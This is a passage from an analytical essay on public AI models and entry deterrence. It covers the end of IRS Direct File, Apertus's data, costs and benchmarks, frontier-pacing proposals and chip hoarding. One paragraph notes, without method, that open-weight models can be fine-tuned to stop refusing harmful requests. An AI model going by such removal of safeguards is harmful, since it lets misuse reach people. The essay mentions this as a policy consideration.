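In July 2025 Congress gave the Treasury $15 million to report on alternatives to Direct File. The Treasury announced Direct File's suspension in October, and in November the IRS told the participating states that the service would not run in 2026 and had no future launch date (AM 920 The Answer, *IRS Direct File won't be available next year*). Ransom told Nextgov that the suspension was in taxpayers' best interests (*IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options*, 2025).

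The companies had worked for this result. In *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, Moynihan (2026) reports that the two largest spent more than $7 million on lobbying in 2025. Moynihan, a public-administration scholar who interviewed about two dozen officials involved in Direct File, also says that Sam Corcos, an official from the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, met industry representatives and then ordered the IRS to end the program.

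The lobbying totals cover other issues too, however, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS’ Direct File* (2025) notes that Republicans had opposed Direct File from the start. The National Taxpayers Union, a campaign group, recalls in *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing* that it greeted the first rumours of the closure with "Goodbye and Good Riddance". A new administration might have closed Direct File without Intuit's lobbying. Moynihan points out that the same administration kept the previous one's improvements to online passport renewal and student-aid applications, which no powerful industry opposed. But those services also did not duplicate a private product, so ideology could explain the difference too.

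In 2026, the first season without Direct File, Free File grew by 4 percent through 10 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-Private Sector Program Filing Up After Agency-Run Site Axed* (2026). If that rate held all year, Free File would gain about 110,000 returns, well under half the number Direct File had handled. On 15 April Warren asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill restoring Direct File, but Crapo objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. The bill would also bar the IRS from signing agreements that limit its ability to offer free filing.

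Restarting Direct File would cost less than starting it did, because its code is public. But Moynihan quotes an IRS employee who said most of the team had resigned, expecting to be laid off. The Economic Security Project's *The Future of Tax Filing* (2026), by people who worked on Direct File, records what they learned for anyone who tries to run such a service again.

### Deterrence without building anything

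In 2002 the IRS had no filing service, so its promise not to offer one took nothing away from existing users or staff. Taxpayers would have gained from a public service but could not miss one they had never used, while the companies knew what they stood to lose. Smith and Zucker, who also worked on Direct File, blame its end partly on its short life. With one year to show its value, it did not become a service that Americans would fight to keep.

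Free File also gave politicians a reason not to pay for a public service. The Treasury justified closing Direct File partly by saying that Free File was open to more people at little cost to the government. That argument relies on the 98 million people who could use Free File, but only 2.7 million did. Cheap AI offers to public bodies could weaken the case for a public model in the same way.

Telephone and cable companies have obtained stronger protection from state legislatures. More than a dozen states restrict city-owned broadband networks. Some forbid cities to sell service to the public, and others require a referendum or make the city charge prices that cover the costs a private company would have. Supporters say these laws protect local taxpayers from failed projects. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that federal law did not stop Missouri from barring its cities from the telecommunications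 business. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not override restrictions in Tennessee and North Carolina. The IRS could have left its agreement with a year's notice, but a city blocked by one of these laws has to persuade the state legislature to change it.

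## The public and cooperative AI models that exist, and what holds them back

Several public bodies and cooperatives have already built AI models, whereas the IRS had no free tax filing service of its own when it promised not to offer one. Switzerland has released two generations of a language model, European universities have trained others, and a cooperative sells models that read old handwriting. Most of the difficulties these providers face would exist even if incumbents didn't object to the competition, though incumbents make some of them worse.

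### Apertus and its shared supercomputer

Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, develop the Apertus models with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. They released the first version in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Each version comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Anyone may download and use the models, even commercially. The team also publishes its training data and code, which makers of open-weight models usually don't release.

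The first version of Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text was not in English. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes stricter data rules than most developers follow. The team used only openly available material and removed personal information. They also dropped every website that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies collected years before the owner objected. To keep it from repeating its training text word for word, they excluded about one token in fifty from the calculation the model learns from, always the same ones in a given passage. To test this, they planted passages from old books in the data up to 128 times. The model recalled these no better than passages it had never seen, except for a few famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, that appear across the web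 in slightly different layouts.

Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, has 10,752 Nvidia chips. Training the larger Apertus model took up to 4,096 of them, at least 6 million chip-hours and an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the main run would have cost about $15 million. Meta alone planned to own about 33 times as many chips as Alps has by the end of 2024. Alps also serves other scientists. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that during that version's training, another project needed the whole machine for about two weeks, and the Apertus team had to work at night and at weekends.

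The Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus, is shorter of cash than of computing time. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, allotted it CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. For 2025 the initiative planned to give its projects 10 to 20 million chip-hours, but only about CHF 2 million for their staff and the time of four full-time engineers. At the same assumed rental price, the computing was worth at least ten times as much as the salaries.

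### How good the model is

Xu and colleagues compared the larger model with other open ones before the final stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions. EuroLLM comes from a European consortium, and OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that also publishes its data. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Average score (%) | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | EuroLLM (22B) | OLMo 3 (32B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
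|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 68.1 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 44.4 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks | 52.7 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus nearly matches Qwen on multilingual tasks but trails it badly in reasoning, mathematics and code, even though Qwen has fewer than half as many parameters. Publishing its training data cannot fully explain the gap, because OLMo also publishes its data and beats Apertus on knowledge and reasoning. Much more of Apertus's training went to languages that OLMo handles poorly, and its results reflect this. The first version translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Meta's Llama 3.3, but scored 67 percent on questions about Switzerland against Llama's 74.

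Version 1.5 is better at using tools and following instructions. The 8-billion-parameter version followed instructions better than all the other models of its size that the team compared, including the open-weight ones. But the larger version got 60 percent of a set of short factual questions wrong, up from 54 percent for its predecessor, and declined to answer another 17 percent.

The distance to the frontier is much greater. LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, a web page that collects test results, lists a score of 27 percent for the first large Apertus model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would score 25 percent, since each question has four possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is no longer the company's strongest model, scored 94 percent. The Apertus team measured 31 percent for its model in its own test. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses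 Apertus in its products, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American ones when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus and an OpenAI model in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. According to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model*, Apertus rose from 40 to 59 percent between versions on what Liip calls its match rate. OpenAI's model rose from 70 to 87 percent over the same updates, so the gap narrowed from 30 to 28 percentage points.

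### Who uses it

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, and Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put the figure at six million in late October 2026. A single automated system can download the model many times, so download counts are a poor measure of use. In September, Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred versions adapted by others.

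Some of these users have needs that a commercial chatbot meets badly. The canton of Ticino translates official documents with Apertus on its own computers, and its migration office benefits most because its files are multilingual and confidential. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour uses the model to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, according to CSCS (2026). Singapore's national AI programme built a version of Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Liip, however, had not used Apertus in any client project.

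The universities mostly leave it to others to run the model for users. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offered it on its own platform from the start (Swisscom, 2025), and CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics. The widest reach comes from Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, which added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant Lumo in September 2026. That made the model available to tens of millions of people, according to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026). Lumo offers several models, however, so the number of people who choose Apertus may be much smaller.

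### A consortium, borrowed chips, a host and a cooperative

EuroLLM covers all 24 official languages of the European Union. Universities and companies in several countries trained it on a Spanish supercomputer that the EU helped fund. It is weaker than Apertus 1.5 on nearly every test, though it has less than a third of the parameters. A newer consortium, OpenEuroLLM, started in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million over three years. That averages less than €2 million per organisation, and the members also have to coordinate across borders.

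The United States lends computing power to researchers instead of building a national model. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the programme over six years, but the pilot relied heavily on gifts from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. Incumbents were helping to fund academic AI research, which suggests they didn't want to stop it. But a university that depends on their credits can't easily compete with them, and the companies can stop giving whenever they like.

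California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law set up a consortium to design it and asked for a report by January 2027, but the legislature still has to provide money.

The Public AI Inference Utility is a nonprofit service that runs models trained by others. It is the official international host for Apertus, and according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), people can use the smaller Apertus 1.5 model without a login. When the service opened in 2025, it relied on donated computing time, and Public AI hoped that governments and institutions would fund it later. The service avoids the cost of training, but it must cover the cost of answering every question, and that cost grows with use.

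READ-COOP, the cooperative behind the handwriting service Transkribus, charges for its service. It grew out of a research project that received about €8 million from the EU. When that money ended in 2019, the project's partners founded the cooperative to keep the service going. Archives and universities can train models on pages they have already transcribed, so members bring data that general AI companies would struggle to collect.

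Charging also solves a problem that Apertus has. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared fisheries and irrigation systems to AI. Ostrom found that shared resources last longer when what people may take matches what they contribute. Transkribus users pay for the pages they process, while companies around the world can use Apertus without paying towards the next version. Their downloads don't use the model up, but Swiss public bodies still have to pay for each new version.

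Serving a specialised market has not protected Transkribus from general-purpose models. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries et al., 2024) tested commercial language models on English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found that they made fewer mistakes than Transkribus, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The companies gained this ability as a by-product, without setting out to compete with a cooperative of archivists, so this is not a case of deterrence. The cooperative's remaining advantages are probably in rarer scripts and languages, and in the trust of archives that want a say in how the service is run.

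### Which obstacles come from the incumbents

The incumbents did not set the Swiss budget, but each new frontier model raises the standard by which ministers and users judge a public one. This would happen even if the incumbents only wanted to beat each other. Lobbying against public funding, as happened with Direct File, would instead be aimed at the public provider.

Getting enough chips is a problem that incumbents may make worse. Switzerland already has a supercomputer, Alps, and the day-to-day limit on Apertus is having to share it with other scientists. Suppliers have helped, with the team and industry partners working together to fix faults in the chips' software. Getting chips will be harder when Alps needs replacing, because the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) will have to buy in a market where much larger customers have reserved supplies in advance.

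Incumbent AI companies are partly to blame for the limited data available to public models. Many website owners began blocking crawlers because commercial AI companies were collecting their pages, and the blocks now most disadvantage developers who obey them, as the developers of Apertus chose to do. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, estimated the effect by training small models with and without the blocked pages. Losing those pages hardly affected the models' general knowledge, but it weakened them in specialised fields such as medicine, where major publishers had opted out. The blocks therefore probably explain little of Apertus's weakness in mathematics.

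Staff are harder to keep than chips. The first Apertus had a core team of seventeen people. Only six of them were in the core team of version 1.5, and two more appear among its other contributors. Some probably finished their doctorates or moved to other research, as people at universities do, so the turnover doesn't show that AI companies hired them away. High salaries elsewhere must make it harder to bring them back. A company that hires good engineers because it needs them worsens the problem, but the hiring would be deterrence only if its main purpose were to break up the team.

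Of the obstacles facing public and cooperative models, the shortage of users is the one incumbents influence most. Incumbents' assistants are already on people's phones and in their office software. Anchisi describes feedback from millions of users as one of the leading companies' greatest advantages, and Apertus had no feedback from everyday use until the Proton agreement. Lumo's users can now choose to send anonymised comments to the researchers. Attracting users with a better product isn't deterrence, but paying to be the default choice is different, and such payments were central to the Google search case.

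Most legal rules burden public providers less than they burden the incumbents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The first large Apertus model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and further training for version 1.5 brought the total to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the threshold, but a larger successor could easily exceed it. In California, the law that created the CalCompute consortium reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

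### Proposals to slow down the frontier

In 2026 the leading developers asked for stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the companies, and letting governments block dangerous training. His plan would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate. The leading developers have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back a product would normally risk breaking that law.

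The safety case for a pause is that AI systems now help build their successors, so a flaw in one could pass into the next before anybody finds it. A company that pauses alone falls behind those that don't. If that is right, only an agreement or a law can bring about a pause, and competition law is an obstacle to an agreement.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that rules written with the leaders' help will cost them little and keep others out. Fixed costs matter here, as in the worked example of entry deterrence, because a large company can easily afford to house a team of evaluators, whereas the Swiss AI Initiative had the equivalent of four engineers to share among its projects. An antitrust exemption could also cover more than safety. If it let the companies discuss prices, chip purchases or the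 terms on which they sell access, it would allow something like the cartels that protected Alcoa.

The charge is weak for the public providers that exist today, because they are nowhere near the limits under discussion and a slower frontier would help them. Suppose the leaders release a much stronger model every six months, and a rule then makes them wait three months before starting the next. Their pace would fall by a third. A follower two years behind that kept up the leaders' old pace would catch up in six years instead of staying two years behind. Apertus has not kept up the leaders' old pace so far.

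The charge is more serious for a public provider whose model does come close to the frontier. Xu and colleagues write that anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. They say Apertus is protected from misuse mainly by its limited capability, not its safety training. An open model at the frontier would lose that protection. A government might then have good reason to block its release, which would also protect the incumbents from a free rival, whether or not the government intended that.

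Some details of a law would help show which aim shaped it. A law written for safety could set its threshold by capability, pay for the testing of public and nonprofit models, and limit the antitrust exemption to safeguard agreements that a regulator can read. It would be hard to defend a developer against Sacks's charge if it opposed all of these provisions but supported the rest of the law.

### Whether a public model is worth building

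*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, argues that the American government should build and staff some AI systems itself, because a government that relies on a few contractors has to accept their terms and loses the expertise to judge their work. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Sitaraman, treats public options as one of several remedies for concentration, alongside utility-style rules. Antoine Bosselut, one of the leaders of Apertus, made a similar argument for Switzerland, telling Swissinfo that American developers could cut the country off overnight and leave it with no control over its future in AI.

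Critics reply that a public model can't keep up, and Liip's figures support them. They also say it isn't needed, because anyone can already download a good open-weight model for free. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so a country worried about being cut off could keep a copy of Qwen. The Apertus team itself relied on one of Alibaba's open-weight models to grade how well answers followed the Swiss AI Charter, the published principles meant to guide Apertus's behaviour.

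The free supply may not last, however, since companies decide each year whether to release the next version. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, and its makers seldom disclose what it was trained on. That lack of disclosure mattered to Singapore's programme and would matter to a hospital or a court. Training a model also builds skills that downloading one does not. These are good reasons for some country or group of countries to maintain the ability to train models, but they don't justify a separate national model in every country.

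Public control over a model's values is a weaker argument so far. When the Apertus team surveyed people about the charter's eleven principles, an average of 97 percent of those who took a side agreed with each one. Principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as preventing harm, are probably too general to settle the cases people disagree about.

Whether a public provider should try to match the frontier depends on its purpose. Imanol Schlag, another leader of the project, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", which seems sensible for an initiative with CHF 20 million over four years. Proton's head of AI, Eamonn Maguire, says Europe's AI has to be competitive or people won't use it. Both can be right, because Ticino's translators need a service that is accurate in four languages and keeps files private, while Lumo's users need a general assistant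 that comes close to the one they already have.

Lower prices are another reason to want a public provider, and they don't require a frontier model either. Like the farmers' unbuilt plant in Sexton's account, a public model could bring down a company's price for a task if it did that task well enough for customers to switch. On present evidence, Apertus could do this for translation between the Swiss national languages, but not for programming.

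For a general assistant, a public provider would do better to run the strongest open-weight model available and add its own data, languages and safeguards than to train a model itself. This removes most of the fixed cost of training, and in the worked example the incumbent could not keep out an entrant whose fixed cost was low enough. The provider could reserve its own training runs for cases where users need to know where the data came from or where nobody else covers the language. It would still need enough chips to answer its users' questions, and would have to buy or rent them in the same market as the incumbents.

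## Advance purchases of chips, memory and data-centre capacity

A public provider looking for chips in late 2026 was competing with AI and cloud companies that had reserved much of the supply years ahead. In the best-known case, OpenAI announced letters of intent on 1 October 2025 with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, and reports soon followed that it would take 40 percent of the world's output. An order of that size would raise the same suspicion as Alcoa's purchases of bauxite and water power, that the buyer wanted to keep supplies from competitors.

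### What the 900,000 wafers meant

AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Most of these chips use it in the form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of DRAM close to the processor. Memory manufacturers measure their output in wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips. All three companies mentioned 900,000 wafers a month but described the figure differently.

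OpenAI (2025) called the figure a production target that Samsung and SK hynix had set. SK Group (2025), the parent of SK hynix, called it the most HBM that OpenAI might need, and said this was more than double what the industry could then make. SK hynix would prepare to meet this demand, but the two sides still had to agree on volumes. Samsung (2025) also treated the figure as OpenAI's projected maximum, but for memory in general, and said it would "contribute toward" meeting that demand. None of these statements committed OpenAI to buy anything.

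The 40 percent comes from a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*. Stargate is the data-centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. The world's factories could process about 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected 2.25 million in 2025. The calculation divides 900,000 wafers a month, the most that OpenAI might eventually want, by the expected capacity for 2025 alone. If capacity kept growing at the same 8.7 percent a year, 900,000 wafers would be 31 percent of it in 2028 and 26 percent in 2030.

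The figure looks less plausible as a purchase given the sellers' share of the market. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project* (2025) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix together hold about 70 percent of the DRAM market. If their share of capacity is similar, OpenAI would have been taking well over half of the DRAM they made.

A year later, no binding contract on that scale had become public. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the number as a target and "not a binding order". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met about 50 Samsung executives near Seoul on 31 October 2026 and then had lunch with SK's chairman, but neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Some business did follow from the letters. Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM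 for OpenAI's first in-house chip, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026), which doesn't give volumes.

Large AI deals often start as letters of intent. Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment. Two months later, Nvidia's finance chief said the plan was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia has since signed letters of intent with SK Group for a partnership worth more than $500 billion that includes memory (Nvidia, 2026).

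### How short memory was in late 2026

There is a real shortage of memory chips. SK hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company expects supply to stay short through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). In October 2025 it had sold its output one year ahead (The Korea Times, 2025, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*). By October 2026 it described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027. Jie cites a forecast that the average price of HBM will rise 121 percent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to a newer, more expensive type.

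SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers. Nam describes them all as cloud companies, while *SK hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out through 2029* (Kwon and Park, 2026) says that they include cloud companies. The reports do not name the customers, so OpenAI may be one of them. The agreements usually last five years, customers pay deposits, and the price follows the market within an agreed range.

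SK hynix describes its capacity as "sold out", but its signed agreements cover a little more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company counts orders still under negotiation as the rest, and it intends to keep the uncontracted part flexible (Park, 2026, *SK hynix: DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029*). It also says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, but a customer that expects to receive half its order has a reason to order double. Electricity companies have the same problem with requests from data-centre developers.

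OpenAI's letters did not start the shortage. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, dates the first price rises to early September 2025, when the big cloud companies were settling their budgets for the following year. Micron, the third large DRAM maker, raised its prices by 30 percent within about two weeks. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the letters, though non-binding, were large enough to change what manufacturers made and charged. That is plausible and would have made the existing shortage worse.

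### Who holds the computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch measures compute by converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on the chip's maximum speed. The estimate relies on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

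Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so it doesn't measure how much compute each AI developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers use.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
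| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI was using about 160 times the capacity of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus. But most of the world's AI compute goes to other uses, including advertising systems and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share within a few years.

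Spending is rising faster than ownership figures reflect. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital goods in a single quarter of 2026, about three quarters of it on chips and other short-lived equipment. SK hynix expects the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60 percent in 2027, according to a Chinese report of its results call (Dong, 2026, *Demand is twice supply*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by Bloomberg's count, which The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes some unrelated items, but also data-centre leases of up to 30 years.

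In Dixit's terms, such a lease is a commitment, because the tenant must pay the rent whether or not a rival appears. The tenant therefore gains by installing any chips that will earn more than they cost to buy and run. The lease commits the tenant to space and power for decades but doesn't fix how many chips it will own.

### What public buyers pay and how long they wait

Researchers have published little on whether public buyers pay more or wait longer than commercial buyers of the same size. In 2024, before the present shortage, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and only a tenth could use H100s, then the standard chip for training. Some said they already waited days for a turn on a shared machine, especially before deadlines.

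Public bodies that bought whole machines early got good prices. The Jülich research centre in Germany runs JUPITER, a European supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as those in Alps. Building it and running it for six years costs about €500 million, or about €21,000 a chip. Renting one such chip continuously for six years at $2.50 an hour would cost about $131,000. This comparison overstates the saving, since no machine is busy all the time, but the gap is large. However, JUPITER opened in September 2025, almost two years after the buyers signed the main contract in October 2023.

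The next purchase will be more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site suitable for a national research programme would cost about $380 million.

A modest public provider may still not need an enormous number of chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve roughly a billion people, or some 870 H100 equivalents per million users. Serving all nine million residents of Switzerland at that rate would take about 7,800, nearly three quarters of the Alps supercomputer. The real need would be higher, because OpenAI probably runs its service more efficiently than a newcomer could, and because AI agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chat. Even so, an incumbent would have to buy almost the entire supply of chips to shut out a small country seeking 10,000. A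 public buyer would more likely get its chips late and at a high price.

### Looking for deterrence

The tests from DuPont's case also apply here, and the first is whether the investment is profitable only if rivals stay out. OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because it had too little capacity, TechRadar reports, and Microsoft said that demand exceeded supply. A company that turns away paying customers benefits from more chips whether or not a Swiss university can buy any. If HBM prices rise as forecast, a long-term contract also saves the buyer money because it bought early.

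Holt and Scheffman's "overbuying", in which a large firm drives up the price of an input to hurt smaller ones, would be an expensive way to attack a public provider. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If memory makes up a fifth of compute costs for every buyer, and OpenAI's extra buying raises the price of memory by 10 percent, OpenAI would pay $1 billion more a year, while the public buyer of a $380 million site would pay $7.6 million more, once. The tactic makes sense only for a company that has already fixed its own price, so that the increase falls on later buyers. SK hynix's long-term agreements offer some of that protection, but only within the agreed price range.

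The comparison with forecasts is less favourable to OpenAI. If SK Group described the figure correctly, OpenAI expected to need more than twice as much HBM as all the world's AI chip makers combined were then getting. OpenAI's computing capacity did triple in 2025, from about 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and would reach 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if it kept tripling every year. Even so, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would need that much HBM within two or three years. If it had paid for 900,000 wafers, the excess would have been good evidence of hoarding.

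Idle chips would be better evidence, but only the companies have the logs that would show them. Chips can also sit idle for ordinary reasons. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power ready for them. An investigator would need to check for this kind of shortage before suspecting a company with unused chips.

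No planning documents about public rivals have emerged, and public remarks provide little evidence either. In October 2026 Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sat in personal computers. This shows that he wanted more memory for data centres, as any AI developer would.

OpenAI signed its letters a month after the Swiss institutes released Apertus, but probably not in response to it. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate in January 2025, and they would have needed the memory even if Apertus had never existed. Nobody has shown that a company reserved supply in response to a government's decision to fund a public model.

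The announcement is the most suspicious part. OpenAI let a number circulate that was far larger than anything it had agreed to buy, much as DuPont's press release made a partial design sound like a complete one. However, exaggeration by a buyer has a different effect from exaggeration by a seller. DuPont's rivals might have built less if they believed that DuPont would supply the market. Memory makers that believe in enormous demand will build more, which eventually helps every buyer. In the meantime, other buyers rush to place orders, which raises the price OpenAI pays. OpenAI therefore more likely wanted to impress investors and persuade suppliers to expand. The suppliers gained too, because the news suggested a long boom in memory.

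Incumbents do not shut out all their rivals. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which trains its own models, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A more useful check for exclusion would be to compare the prices and delivery dates that a cloud company offers a public model developer with those it offers a start-up of the same size. Contracts would show these terms, and a government could ask to see them as a condition of buying the company's cloud services.

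The ordinary explanation, that paying customers use the capacity and the leading developers fear falling behind each other, therefore fits the evidence much better. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If any of the early buying is meant to leave someone short of supplies, the most likely target is another leading developer. The race harms public buyers incidentally, as it does a hospital that needs new computers.

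The memory makers deserve at least as much scrutiny. Samsung and SK hynix took about 64 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they benefit from a shortage. Both companies pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. SK hynix plans to build new factory buildings early but equip them only as demand requires. This is prudent in an industry that has often built too much, but it also keeps supply from outpacing orders.

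### How quickly a reserve loses its value

Reserved capacity could keep a public provider out even if its owner did not intend to deter anyone, depending on how long the capacity gives the owner an advantage. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a 75 percent score on a graduate-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for a tiny fraction of a cent a question.

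At that pace, work that cost $100 million a year to run would cost about $600,000 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of fivefold to tenfold a year, which would still cut the cost to between $1 million and $4 million. A rival needs so few chips for work at that level that nobody can keep it out by reserving them, so chip reservations protect an advantage much less well than titanium dioxide plants did.

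These are the costs of running a model, and a provider benefits only if its model is as efficient as the best new ones. Open-weight releases can supply such a model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It ranked third on a broad index of model performance, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company then had to stop accepting new subscribers temporarily because it could not serve them all. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. Running the largest open-weight models therefore requires a lot of the kind of memory that is in short supply.

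A fixed budget also buys less frontier training each year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. A public budget that could have paid for one frontier training run in 2024 would pay for about a twelfth of one in 2026. A country that waits for the shortage to end in 2030 will face much larger models and will have lost several years of practice in training models.

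Advance purchases therefore protect incumbents best in two markets: the most capable models, and services for very large numbers of people. They give incumbents little protection in tasks that last year's models already do well, such as translation or searching archives. Existing public providers mostly work on such tasks, so advance purchases threaten them less. A government that wanted a public assistant as good as the leading commercial one would still be at a disadvantage.

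### Rules against unused capacity

The closest precedent for government action against companies that hold capacity without using it is the European gas market. Former national monopolies had long-term contracts for most of the pipeline capacity at the borders, so a newcomer could find a pipeline fully booked but only partly full. Under EU rules adopted in 2012, pipeline operators can resell capacity at congested border points if the holder does not plan to use it the next day. Regulators can also take back a long-term booking if the holder uses less than 80 percent of it over a year and cannot justify this. The daily rule is workable because operators meter every flow and units of pipeline capacity are interchangeable. Regulators have seldom used the long-term rule, which leaves holders plenty of room to argue that their low use was justified.

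The European Commission achieved more with competition cases. GDF Suez promised in 2009 to reduce its long-term bookings to less than half of French import capacity, and E.ON made a similar promise for part of the German network in 2010. The Commission suspected the Italian company ENI of withholding unused capacity and of deliberately not expanding its pipelines. ENI settled in 2010 by agreeing to sell its shares in three of them, one to a lender controlled by the Italian state. These settlements capped or removed each company's hold on capacity, so nobody had to prove how much of it was unused on a given day.

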